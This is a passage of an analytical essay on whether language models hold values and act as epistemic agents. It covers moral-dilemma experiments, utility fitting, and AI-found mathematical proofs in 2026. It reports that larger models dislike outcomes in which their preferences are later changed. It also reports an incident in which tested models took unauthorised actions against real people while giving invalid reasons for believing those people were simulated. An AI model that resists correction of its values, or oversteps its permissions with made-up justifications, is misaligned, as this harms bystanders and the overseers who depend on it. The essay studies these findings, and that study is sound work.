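Whether to act on a doubtful conclusion depends partly on the consequences of being wrong. According to Quattrociocchi and colleagues, a language model faces no such consequences, and two of their seven faults rest on this idea. The motivation fault is that emotions and goals direct human judgement, while a model computes its answer without wanting anything. The value fault, in their account, is that a person who condemns an act takes a position that others can hold them to, and may lose a friend or a job over it, while a model only predicts likely wording and suffers nothing if it later contradicts itself.

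In their view, training on human preferences only makes a model behave as if it had values, and it can backfire. They give the example of a model that, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, would allow someone to torture a woman but not to harass her.

### Harassment, torture and a nuclear apocalypse

The example comes from *Surprising gender biases in GPT* (Fulgu and Capraro, 2024). Capraro also co-wrote the fault-line paper. Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 whether it was acceptable to harass, abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. GPT-4 answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They asked each harassment question 50 times and each abuse or torture question 20 times, always in a fresh chat. The table gives the average ratings.

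| Act | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Harass | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Abuse | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| Torture | 4.25 | 4.74 |

GPT-4 answered "strongly disagree" every time it rated harassing or abusing a woman. For sacrificing one person of unspecified gender, its average rating was 3.61, on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Its ratings therefore showed stronger disagreement with harassing a woman than with sacrificing somebody's life. Its average for torture was 4.25, which is within one standard error of the midpoint, so it was close to neutral on torture and it is an overstatement to say that it accepted it.

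Harassing someone is no obvious way to stop a nuclear weapon, so Fulgu and Capraro also wrote a more coherent story, in which a bomb-disposal expert can obtain the disarming code only by using violence on one particular bystander. GPT-4's average rating was 6.40 when Amanda would use violence on Adam and 1.75 when Andrew would use it on Anna. It was 3.85 with two men and 3.10 with two women.

In a separate experiment, Fulgu and Capraro asked GPT-4 to directly rank the acts in the table along with sacrificing a person. In 18 of 20 attempts, it ranked sacrificing a person as the worst, followed by torture, abuse and harassment, and made no distinction between women and men. This ranking therefore contradicted the order implied by the model's separate ratings.

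Fulgu and Capraro attribute the bias to the training after pretraining, when developers try to make models sensitive to the treatment of women. They point out that people do not usually show the same bias. In a survey they cite, only 13% of participants considered rape a worse crime than homicide, so presumably very few would consider harassment worse than homicide. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test a model that had only been pretrained.

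If they are right, the case doesn't fit well with the claim it is meant to illustrate. A model that only predicted what people write should give verdicts like people's, but GPT-4's were more extreme. It seems to have acquired a firm disposition in training, though one that responded to particular combinations of words and ignored the nuclear war. Such a disposition is a poor moral principle, but having it is different from having no values at all.

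The contradiction between ratings and rankings also occurs in people. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites research in which people judge options differently depending on whether they see them together or separately. Also, only GPT-4, a model from 2023, was tested on the dilemmas, so the numbers may not hold for the models of 2026.

### Fitting utilities to a model's choices

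A handful of dilemmas can show that a model is inconsistent in places, but not whether its preferences are consistent overall. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a utility function could describe a model's choices across hundreds of outcomes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the preferred outcome always has the higher number.

Suppose a model chooses between three gifts, two at a time. It picks a parrot over a bicycle, a bicycle over a book, and a parrot over a book. We can describe these choices by scoring the parrot 3, the bicycle 2 and the book 1, since the model always picks the gift with the higher score. If it picks the book over the parrot instead, its choices form a cycle and no scores fit them, because the parrot's score would have to be both higher and lower than the book's. Two of the eight possible patterns of answers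 are cycles, so a model that chose by tossing a coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

Models do not always make the same choice twice. Mazeika and colleagues therefore let the utility of each outcome vary at random around a mean, which gives

P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If the three gifts have means of 1, 0.5 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick the parrot over the bicycle 69% of the time and over the book 84% of the time. The formula can therefore fail. If the model usually picked the book over the parrot, no choice of means would fit all three results.

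The researchers gave 23 models such choices, using 500 outcomes that ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each question in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent. In the largest models, the probability of a preference cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes was below 1%. Fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

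This is strong evidence that the answers are not haphazard, but consistency alone does not amount to having values. A program that always chose the outcome that came first alphabetically would never produce a cycle either. It matters more whether the rankings make sense as preferences and whether they guide a model's other behavior.

Mazeika and colleagues have some evidence on both points. They wrote 20 scenarios in which each starting point had a different chance of leading to a good or a bad ending. One might lead to the good ending 70% of the time, and another 20%. Larger models tended to rank the starting points as if they valued them for the endings they led to. The pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so it was not merely the result of a formula flexible enough to fit any ranking. This counts against the motivation fault, at least if having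 an aim includes preferring the means to it.

They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire at a museum in Boston. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which shows that the rankings carry over from choosing "A" or "B" to writing an answer. But a model that simply favoured the most famous painting would also pass this test. The choice is also hypothetical, so the test covers only what models write when no painting is at risk.

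Mazeika and colleagues also tested outcomes in which a model's own preferences would later be reversed. Larger models tended to dislike these outcomes more when the preference was strong. A model that answers this way chooses as if its values mattered to it, but the researchers say their results do not show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

It is less clear whose preferences the utilities describe. To compare models with politicians, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages, and computed utilities for each. It is implausible that Llama held all these political views, and a chatbot's usual utilities might similarly belong to the assistant it has learned to play. Someone who thinks models have values could reply that developers train a chatbot to play this one part nearly all the time, which makes the part hard to distinguish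 from the chatbot's own character.

### Ten American lives for one Japanese life

The most widely disputed of these findings concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between outcomes involving different numbers of people in different countries, then fitted a utility curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. The curves imply that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also placed its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The same model might deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly.

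Because of the logarithm, such ratios depend heavily on a, which measures how strongly the number of lives affects a model's preferences. If a is the same for two countries, the exchange rate between them is exp((b₁ − b₂)/a). When b₁ exceeds b₂ by 1, one life in the first country is worth about 2.7 in the second if a is 1, and about 55 if a is 0.25. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce a large exchange rate if the model barely distinguishes saving ten people from saving a hundred. The ratio may partly measure this insensitivity to numbers, which is a different moral failing from valuing American lives less.

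Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same model, GPT-4o, and the same 11 countries, but changed the answer options. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, GPT-4o again favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle, it chose "No preference" for every pair. They conclude that the answers result largely from how researchers ask, and that treating them as biases within the model is risky.

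The neutral answers undermine the claim that GPT-4o has a settled view that an American life is worth a tenth of a Japanese one. But they don't explain the forced choices, which should have produced no consistent order among the countries if the model had no leaning at all. A person may sincerely say that two job candidates are equally good and still pick the taller one whenever they have to choose. Which answer matters depends on how the model is used. A system that allocates scarce ambulances cannot answer "No preference", so its forced choices would determine who gets one.

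The order and labels of the options also affect models' answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 survey questions to five models and changed only whether the options ran up or down the scale, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. Answers often shifted by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries in people's answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" changed models' moral verdicts. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, addresses the order bias but cannot show what a model would have said if it could have abstained.

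Some of the changes are less damning, because thinking about reasons ought to change some judgements. In another experiment, Khan and colleagues asked models to compare job applicants' letters rewritten to convey different cultural values, and the ratings shifted most when the models had to give reasons first. They also acknowledge that their experiments cover a limited range and do not show that such evaluations are worthless.

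The two bodies of evidence are easier to reconcile if models are consistent within one kind of question but not across different kinds. *Language Model Moral Competence* describes a 2024 study by Nunes and colleagues that found this pattern in GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Each model was reasonably consistent within a questionnaire on abstract values and within a set of concrete cases, but its abstract values explained only 1 to 10% of the variation in its concrete judgements. The figure for people was 17 to 38%, so their abstract values also seem to be a weak guide to their concrete judgements, though a better one than the models' are.

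### Moral performance and moral competence

In his Scientific American article, Quattrociocchi says that models can reproduce the vocabulary of care, duty and rights, and discuss what would have happened in other circumstances, without deliberating. The wording of an answer does not show whether he is right, because a model that did deliberate might write the same sentences.

A 2026 paper in *Nature*, by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, proposes a way to make the question testable. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the paper distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is basing those answers on morally relevant considerations. A model that advises against lying to one's spouse performs well. If it is also competent, its advice should change if the lie protects a surprise party, but not if the lie is told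 on a Tuesday instead of a Monday.

The researchers therefore recommend varying each question in ways that matter morally and in ways that do not, the same method used in the matched pairs of car-wash questions. They also recommend new dilemmas, because the familiar ones and the commentary on them are already in the models' training data. One of their own dilemmas involves artificial insemination and complicated family relationships. Researchers should also vary the format, since models have produced opposite answers to the same question in multiple-choice and open-ended form.

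Fulgu and Capraro's dilemmas amount to a test of this kind. Most people would agree that the victim's sex is irrelevant to whether violence is justified to stop a nuclear bomb, yet changing it shifted GPT-4's average rating by up to 3.3 points. This is good evidence that GPT-4 was incompetent on those questions, but weaker evidence that it had no values, because bigots also base judgments on irrelevant features and they clearly have values.

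Competence in this sense also does not require a model to have anything at stake. If its verdicts followed the relevant considerations through every variation, it would pass, even though nothing would happen to it if it were wrong. The value fault could then be real without affecting the quality of the model's advice. The *Nature* researchers care about competence because they expect it to be the best evidence that a model will keep behaving well in untested cases. They give allocating organs for transplant as an example of a decision that would need such evidence.

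Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the paper, does not believe that current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be. According to the paper, the tests needed to decide the matter do not yet exist, which supports doubt more than denial. Some of the difficulty will remain even with better tests, because moral norms differ between cultures. If a model changed its verdict when a story was moved to another country, it might be responding to a local norm or to a prejudice, and evaluators would have to settle the moral question before grading the answer.

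In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar warn that existing evaluations may not adequately assess the moral reasoning that models need as advisers and autonomous agents. But grading a model's written reasoning has a weakness, because that reasoning may have played no part in producing the verdict. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing the facts of a case and checking whether the verdict changes.

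### Judging an action harmful and taking it anyway

All these experiments record what models say, but models may act differently. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) reports that in July 2026 models under test took unauthorised actions against real people who had no part in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that in replays Anthropic's Mythos 5 often went ahead even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. They also found that it often gave invalid reasons for believing those people were simulated.

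People also act against their own judgement. A smoker who resolves to stop and then lights a cigarette shows weakness of will, which is similar to keeping a belief one considers unjustified. We do not usually conclude that the resolution was insincere, because the smoker also hides the lighter, regrets the cigarette and tries again the next day. When a model takes an action it has described as harmful, we need similar evidence before we can conclude that it failed to live up to a value. For instance, it might take the action less often as the expected harm grows, or choose a harmless method when one would work equally well.

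The comparison also assumes that the smoker remembers the resolution while lighting up. A model that gives a judgement about harm when asked separately may not have used that judgement when it acted, just as models that could say what a car wash is for still recommended walking there. Researchers could test this by asking for the judgement immediately before the action. If the model then held back, the problem would be that it had failed to apply what it could already state. If it went ahead, its behaviour would be closer to weakness of will. Inventing poor reasons why nobody real is involved looks more like self-deception, which lets a person keep a principle and break it without noticing the conflict.

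In either case, a model's account of its values predicts its behavior poorly. This supports Quattrociocchi and colleagues' suspicion of moral language in chatbots. It does not show that the model has no values or goals, because we would need to know what did drive the action, and explaining it as "the pursuit of the task" already attributes a goal to the model.

### Values and a concern for truth

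An epistemic agent, in the narrow sense of something that forms, tests and revises beliefs, may not need moral values. Most people have no personal stake in the number of moons around Mars, but they can believe that there are two and would change their minds if astronomers found a third. A detective who does not care whether a murderer goes to prison can still assess the fingerprint evidence properly. Personal stakes can even make judgement worse, as when admitting a mistake would be humiliating. So the value fault could describe a real difference between people and models without showing whether models have beliefs.

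A lack of motivation matters more to the broad sense of epistemic agency, because a system without aims could not pursue knowledge. Whether a model has aims depends largely on what counts as an aim. Judged by its behaviour, a coding agent that keeps revising a program until it passes its tests is pursuing a goal, although a person set that goal and the agent may feel nothing when it succeeds.

Testing and revising beliefs seem to require some concern for truth, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models care about truth. If caring is a feeling, no experiment described here contradicts them. But we can also define this concern by behavior. Someone who cares about truth checks a claim when possible, gives up an answer that fails the check, and does not switch to another answer merely because the listener would prefer it. A system could do all this without feelings.

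Stakes can encourage such habits. In the film experiments, people who stood to lose money were generally more willing to leave a question unanswered. Penalizing wrong answers during training may have a similar effect on a model, and researchers can measure whether its caution lasts once the penalties stop.

There is some evidence that training can change a model's preferences broadly. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly using profiles drawn from US census data, then trained a model to match the assembly's preferences on public policy. The model's political bias fell, even in scenarios that were not in the training data. Similar training might also strengthen a preference for accurate answers over pleasing ones.

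GPT-4's ratings suggest how this could go wrong. If Fulgu and Capraro are right, developers wanted a model that treated the mistreatment of women as serious, but they got one that reacted to "harass" and "abuse" and hardly at all to "torture". Training for honesty could likewise teach a model to write "I may be wrong" in the right places without making it more responsive to evidence. Rewarding models for checkable answers makes this less likely, but the answers to most moral and political questions can't be checked.

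The method proposed in *Nature* could help detect this failure. Researchers could change what the user hopes to hear, or whether the model has reason to expect its answer to be checked, and separately change the evidence in the question. A model with a working concern for truth should give the same answer whatever the user hopes to hear, and a different one when the evidence points the other way.

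## Mathematical proofs found by AI in 2026

Mathematics is useful for testing the claim that models only complete patterns, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on what the reader hopes to hear. In February 2026, before the year's largest results, two groups of researchers disagreed in *Nature* about how much a model's successes show.

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that such proofs are strong evidence of intelligence. We cannot observe another person's intelligence directly, so we infer it as the best explanation of what the person does. Chen and colleagues apply the same standard to language models, which solve new mathematical problems, pass professional exams and write working programs. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California, they distinguish three levels of evidence. They hold that models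 have reached the first two, ordinary conversation and expert performance, the latter including gold medals at mathematical olympiads. The third level is revolutionary scientific discovery, which they don't require because few people achieve it either.

Chen and colleagues also answer the charge that models are parrots by arguing that current models can solve problems that are new to them, and that all intelligence has to extract structure from correlations. To the charge that models have no world model, they reply that having one only requires being able to predict what would happen if circumstances were different. By that standard, a model knows something about the world if it can tell that a dropped glass will break on tiles but survive on a mattress. That standard is lenient, since the taxi networks predicted legal turns well even though their map of Manhattan was incoherent.

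Quattrociocchi and colleagues, this time with Gary Marcus, replied that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people from those without, and could then sort photographs they had never seen. In their view, this doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly. They also prefer an older definition of general intelligence, the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments. They argue that models don't meet this definition because they lack persistent goals, struggle with long reasoning, and depend on people to set their tasks and correct their work.

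By February, AI had helped to settle some of the many problems posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century Hungarian mathematician. In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite the mathematician Terence Tao's view that these solutions came mainly from rapidly searching and recombining existing techniques. They add that some Erdős problems had stayed open because they were obscure.

Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved within months, mostly by searching the literature. Two mathematicians, Sawhney and Sellke, used ChatGPT to find overlooked solutions to nine problems and partial solutions to 11 more, which is useful but different from finding new proofs.

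### Whether only one of the two is a black box

A letter that *Nature* published in April objects to comparing people and models in this way at all. *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, by the letter's author, Vannacci, argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we don't know in detail how their brains produce their behaviour, and have no better explanation of it. Language models, by contrast, were built by engineers, and we know that they work by statistical optimisation of next-token prediction. Their size makes particular outputs hard to trace, but Vannacci considers the models complex rather than mysterious. On this view, the mechanism already explains the behaviour, so anyone who also attributes intelligence to the models must show that the mechanism can't account for everything they do.

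This makes intelligence depend on our ignorance of the mechanism that produces behaviour. If neuroscientists traced every step from hearing a question to answering it, we would have to stop calling people intelligent by the same reasoning. Vannacci also treats the training goal as a sufficient explanation, which is the redescription fallacy again. GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the models of late 2026 all learned to predict tokens, so that shared goal can't explain why only the later models prove theorems.

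But Vannacci is right that the two cases differ. Language models learned from text that intelligent people wrote, so sounding intelligent is weaker evidence of intelligence from a model than from a person. A good exam answer may closely resemble thousands in the training data. Imitation is a much less plausible explanation for a proof nobody had found, because there was no such proof to imitate.

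### From forgotten papers to the Riemann hypothesis

In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The model used algebraic number theory, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) notes that its written reasoning shows how it reached the result. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic presented a counterexample, found by Claude Fable 5, to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (Schneier, 2026) could still sort AI's results into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques.

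The autumn results are harder to sort that way. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid's velocity changes under pressure, friction and outside forces. The proof shows that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. If all of them ran the whole time, that is about 100 years of work for a single agent.

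How much of the idea came from people is in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. Such disputes are hard to settle even when everyone cooperates. Epoch AI runs *open problems*, a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, and credits a solution to AI only if the core ideas clearly came from AI. It excluded one solution after an author said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI reasoning.

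On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The average result took about three hours of the computing available to a ChatGPT Pro subscriber, too little for a swarm of 10,000 agents to have worked on each problem. OpenAI says that almost every result came from a single agent working from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

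One of the October papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the function have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Alpöge proved the full hypothesis on 20 November, working with internal Claude models.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had fallen in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The earlier record for a single year was four. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share in the October release, 78 of 372. This matters because one can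 sometimes find a counterexample by trying many candidates, but no number of examples proves a statement about infinitely many cases.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

One of the October proofs settles a question in computer science, and an expert explained how it works the night it appeared. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) summarises the Unique Games Conjecture as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough.

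Suppose we have to paint each room of a large building red, green or blue. Each rule links two rooms and pairs each colour in one with exactly one colour in the other. For example, if the kitchen is red the hall must be blue, if the kitchen is green the hall must be red, and if the kitchen is blue the hall must be green. The game is called "unique" because the colour of the kitchen leaves only one allowed colour for the hall. If some way of painting obeys every rule, we can find it quickly. We pick a colour for one room and follow the rules to all the rooms connected to it. If that leads to a contradiction, we try another colour, and we succeed after at most three attempts.

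Now suppose that even the best way of painting breaks 1% of the rules. If we follow one of those rules, we paint the next room the wrong colour, and the mistake spreads to the rooms after it. The conjecture states that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a building where we could obey at least 99% of the rules from one where we could obey at most 1%. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. The conjecture makes the same claim with 1 − ε and ε in place of 99% and 1%, however small ε is.

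Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture sets a limit for a range of optimisation problems. In one of them, Max Cut, the task is to divide a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always gets at least 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more is NP-hard.

Researchers usually prove that a puzzle is hard by turning a problem already known to be hard into that puzzle. They write the solution in a code, a redundant form that lets them catch most false solutions by checking a few random places. Earlier work used the long code and the short code. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who is married to Aaronson and had worked towards a proof for years, wrote that the AI proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built recursively.

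Moshkovitz thought much less of the writing. She complained that the paper cites earlier results without saying why they apply, that many citations are irrelevant, and that nobody could read it without help from AI. The proof is still correct, and a proof checker has verified it. This is the reverse of epistemia, because the prose was unconvincing but the claim passed a strict check.

### What remains of the February reply

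These results refute the part of the reply about mathematics. The new code is a construction experts had not thought of, so recombining existing techniques no longer adequately explains what models do. The obscurity of the problems can't explain the results either, since three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when rumours of an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture spread in September. A system that could not sustain long reasoning would not have produced the 199-page paper on the zeta function.

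Many of the results recombine known methods. Leech and colleagues think the zeta-function paper contains little original work apart from a new sieve and a way to make two existing methods compatible. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of comments from mathematicians, Roman Sauer reports recognising one of his own techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and observed that mathematicians are also said to have only a few tricks that they reuse. If recombining known methods meant that a model was not an epistemic agent, many mathematicians would not be epistemic agents either.

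The new idea in a proof is sometimes to abandon an old approach. In 1970, mathematicians learned that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. They hoped to extend this result to solutions in fractions by describing the whole numbers using equations about fractions, but nobody could find a suitable description. The October proof settles the question for fractions without such a description.

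These results are more consistent with the claim that models depend on people. People chose the problems, and they chose ones with precise statements, which few problems outside mathematics have. Nothing in these results suggests that a model has lasting goals of its own.

Similar outputs can come from different processes, but this point is weaker for proofs than for pigeons. A pigeon that pecks at random will sort half the photographs correctly, but nobody writes 199 pages of valid argument by luck. The process that produced them must be good at avoiding false steps, even if it is little like human thought. The pigeon argument therefore supports the view that models reason differently from people much better than it supports the view that they evaluate nothing.

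The model still failed on most of the problems it tried. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and got 372 results, or 9%. The rate was lower in a controlled test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They gave five publicly known models 68 open Erdős problems, chosen for their interest and difficulty, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. These failures do not show that a system cannot judge, since mathematicians have also failed to solve these problems, but they are a reason not to treat the autumn's successes as typical of how models handle hard questions.

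### What a proof checker does

Lean, the checker that accepted the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs. A small part of the Lean program confirms that each step follows from the assumptions, the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules of logic. Who wrote the proof and how well it reads don't affect the result.

A student might try to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing both numbers as 2m, where m is a whole number, and noting that their sum, 4m, is even. This argument covers only the case where the two numbers are equal. Lean would reject it because nothing in the assumptions makes the second number twice the same m. Lean would accept the proof if the student instead wrote the numbers as 2m and 2n, where n is also a whole number, and their sum as 2(m + n).

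Formal proofs used to be very slow to write. *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (Thakker, 2026) gives a traditional figure of 40 hours of work per textbook page, and reports that the Lean verification of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof took 17 hours in total.

Lean does not check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. If someone had mistakenly defined "even" to include every whole number, a proof that all sums are even would pass the check and be worthless. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original, and Leech and colleagues noted four days after the October release that nobody had yet confirmed the match. This comparison is easy for some results. The statement about the zeta function is nine lines long and uses the definition already in Lean's standard library, so there is little room for a mistake.

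Only 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". Within days of the release, OpenAI's records showed three withdrawn proofs and 14 that had needed repairs. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level.

### Where the evaluation happens

Someone who thinks that models only complete patterns could argue that Lean did all the evaluating. On this view, the model writes plausible proofs and Lean rejects the invalid ones, so the process can prove a theorem without the model judging anything.

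Lean checks whether a step is valid, not whether it is useful. It accepts adding zero to both sides of an equation any number of times. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps, and each step has 20 valid moves, of which only one leads towards the theorem. There are then 20⁵⁰, or about 10⁶⁵, valid sequences of moves. If 10,000 agents had each tested a million sequences a second for 88 hours, they would have tested about 3 × 10¹⁵. Real theorems have more than one proof, so the figures are only an illustration, but no plausible correction would make up a difference that large. The model, or many copies of it together with the code that coordinates them, must therefore rule out nearly all the sequences before they are tested.

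A system can choose promising moves without having beliefs. A chess program scores positions and discards bad moves, but few people think it believes anything. An epistemic agent in the narrow sense must also test and revise what it believes. An agent that conjectures an intermediate result, finds that it fails and stops relying on it does something very similar, at least until the task ends. Lean may supply the test, but the agent still does the revising.

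Alternatively, the agent may just retry at random until something passes, without revising anything. Researchers could test this by giving it error messages that belong to another proof. If it repaired its proofs equally well, it would only be resampling, but if its repairs got much worse, it must have been using the information about what went wrong. Outsiders can't tell which is happening from the October release, because OpenAI published prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results.

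A similar question is whether the model reported its own failures on the 3,600 or so problems without a published result. A system that could only produce plausible text would have offered a "proof" for all of them. If the model reported that it had failed, it was suspending judgement on a large scale, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues say a model cannot do. If it confidently claimed success each time and a checker or a mathematician rejected the attempts, the caution came from outside the model. It would be useful to know how many of the rejected attempts the model had described as complete.

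Mathematicians also rely on others to check their work. In 1993 Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and a referee's questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor closed the following year. People still credit Wiles with judgment, not merely with producing plausible text. He had spent seven years rejecting his own ideas before any referee saw the manuscript, and he knew how to use the referee's objection. A model that finds a long proof must also have rejected many ideas on the way, and one that repairs a proof after Lean rejects it is in a similar position to Wiles after the referee's report.

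Wiles could explain his proof to others and say why each part was needed, whereas Moshkovitz's complaints suggest that the model was bad at this. She did get a sensible account of one part by asking GPT-6 Astra, which assembled it from claims scattered through the paper. But explaining a proof and finding one are separate skills, and some good mathematicians are poor at explaining.

So the model and the checker seem to evaluate these proofs together, each doing something the other can't. The division between them is also less sharp than it looks, because reinforcement learning has already shaped the model according to which of its earlier answers passed a check. Cabitza and Colombo, who judge the whole practice and not the model alone, would also count the people who choose the problems and compare the statements as part of the evaluation. But if the model itself discards most false leads,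 the claim that it evaluates nothing is wrong, at least for mathematics.

### Law, medicine and news

Much of this depends on the proof checker. Lean can check proofs quickly, with little compute and as often as an agent needs, and no one has to recheck the logic of a proof that passes. Few other subjects have a comparable checker.

In medicine, the nearest equivalent is the patient's outcome, but it is slow to appear and ambiguous. Suppose the right drug cures 60% of patients and the wrong one cures 50%. A cure then multiplies the odds that the doctor chose the right drug by only 1.2, and a system that learned from a handful of such cases would learn mostly noise. Telling the two drugs apart takes a large trial, and no hospital can run one for every decision.

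The February reply by Quattrociocchi and colleagues has some evidence about this that the proofs do not address. It cites a 2025 study in which models stayed accurate on medical questions even without key information, and became unstable when the questions changed slightly. A model that gives the right diagnosis without the information needed to support it is probably relying on something else, such as the kinds of answer that examiners tend to want. Lean rules out the corresponding fault in mathematics, because a proof no longer passes if someone deletes an assumption it needs.

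With news, people often disagree about what would count as a check. NewsGuard's ratings are reviewers' judgements, so a model that learned to match them would reproduce any mistakes in them. Scoring a model by its agreement with NewsGuard also doesn't penalise shortcuts, such as judging a site by its web address.

The habits that a model acquires in mathematics might still help elsewhere. A model that has learned to look for the weak step in a proof may also look for one in a legal argument, and Chen and colleagues count transfer between distant subjects among the signs of intelligence. Separate tests would be needed to show whether this happens, and they would have to use questions with known answers, which cover the easier part of the subject. For example, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist and are quoted accurately, but it can't confirm in the same way that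 they support the client. Two competent judges may read every page and still disagree about that.

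## Google DeepMind's proposal to treat models as epistemic agents

In March 2026, Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research proposed calling some AI systems epistemic agents because of what the systems do. They left open whether these systems have justified beliefs. Their starting point is that people already rely on language models to answer questions about law, medicine and the news, where most answers can't be checked quickly.

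The proposal defines an epistemic AI agent as one that can pursue epistemic goals without sustained human input and whose actions shape what others come to know. Epistemic goals are aims such as acquiring information, understanding something or avoiding error. A thermometer informs people but pursues no goals, so it fails the first condition. A chatbot that answers one question about a car wash barely meets that condition, because a person begins and ends the task. An agent that searches for new drug trials every night and rewrites the guidance that a hospital's doctors read would meet both. The label therefore suits some systems built around language models better than it suits the models themselves.

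### Reliability without belief

Marchal and colleagues connect their approach with reliabilism, a theory that the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. The theory holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A birdwatcher who recognises robins at a glance can justifiably believe there is a robin in the garden, even if she can't say how she knows.

If reliabilism is right, Quattrociocchi and colleagues are wrong that epistemia is a problem even when every answer is accurate. Someone who forms beliefs by asking a system that is nearly always right is using a reliable process, so the beliefs are justified even though nobody evaluated them. The two groups disagree about what justifies a belief, which no experiment on a language model could settle.

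Reliabilism has its own difficulty, the generality problem, because a process's reliability depends on how broadly the process is defined. Suppose a model is right about 98% of capital cities and 10% of visual details in obscure films. If 90 of its next 100 questions are about capitals and the rest are about such details, about 89% of its answers will be right. Its answer about the colour of a turtle in one of those films comes from a process that is right 89% of the time if the process includes all 100 answers, but 10% of the time if it includes only those about film details. The narrower figure is surely more useful, but users seldom know it.

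The definition mostly doesn't address whether models form beliefs. Quattrociocchi and colleagues deny that models are epistemic agents in the narrow sense, and Marchal and colleagues reply with a definition in the broad sense. But Marchal and colleagues also describe an agent in general as something that acts on its environment to achieve its goals, given its beliefs about that environment. Taken literally, this means a system without beliefs is not an agent of any kind. They could answer that "belief" here means only a stored estimate of the situation, like a robot vacuum cleaner's map of a room. That is a reasonable answer, though an internal state that carries information and guides action is close to what many philosophers mean by a belief.

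### Competence, falsifiability and virtue

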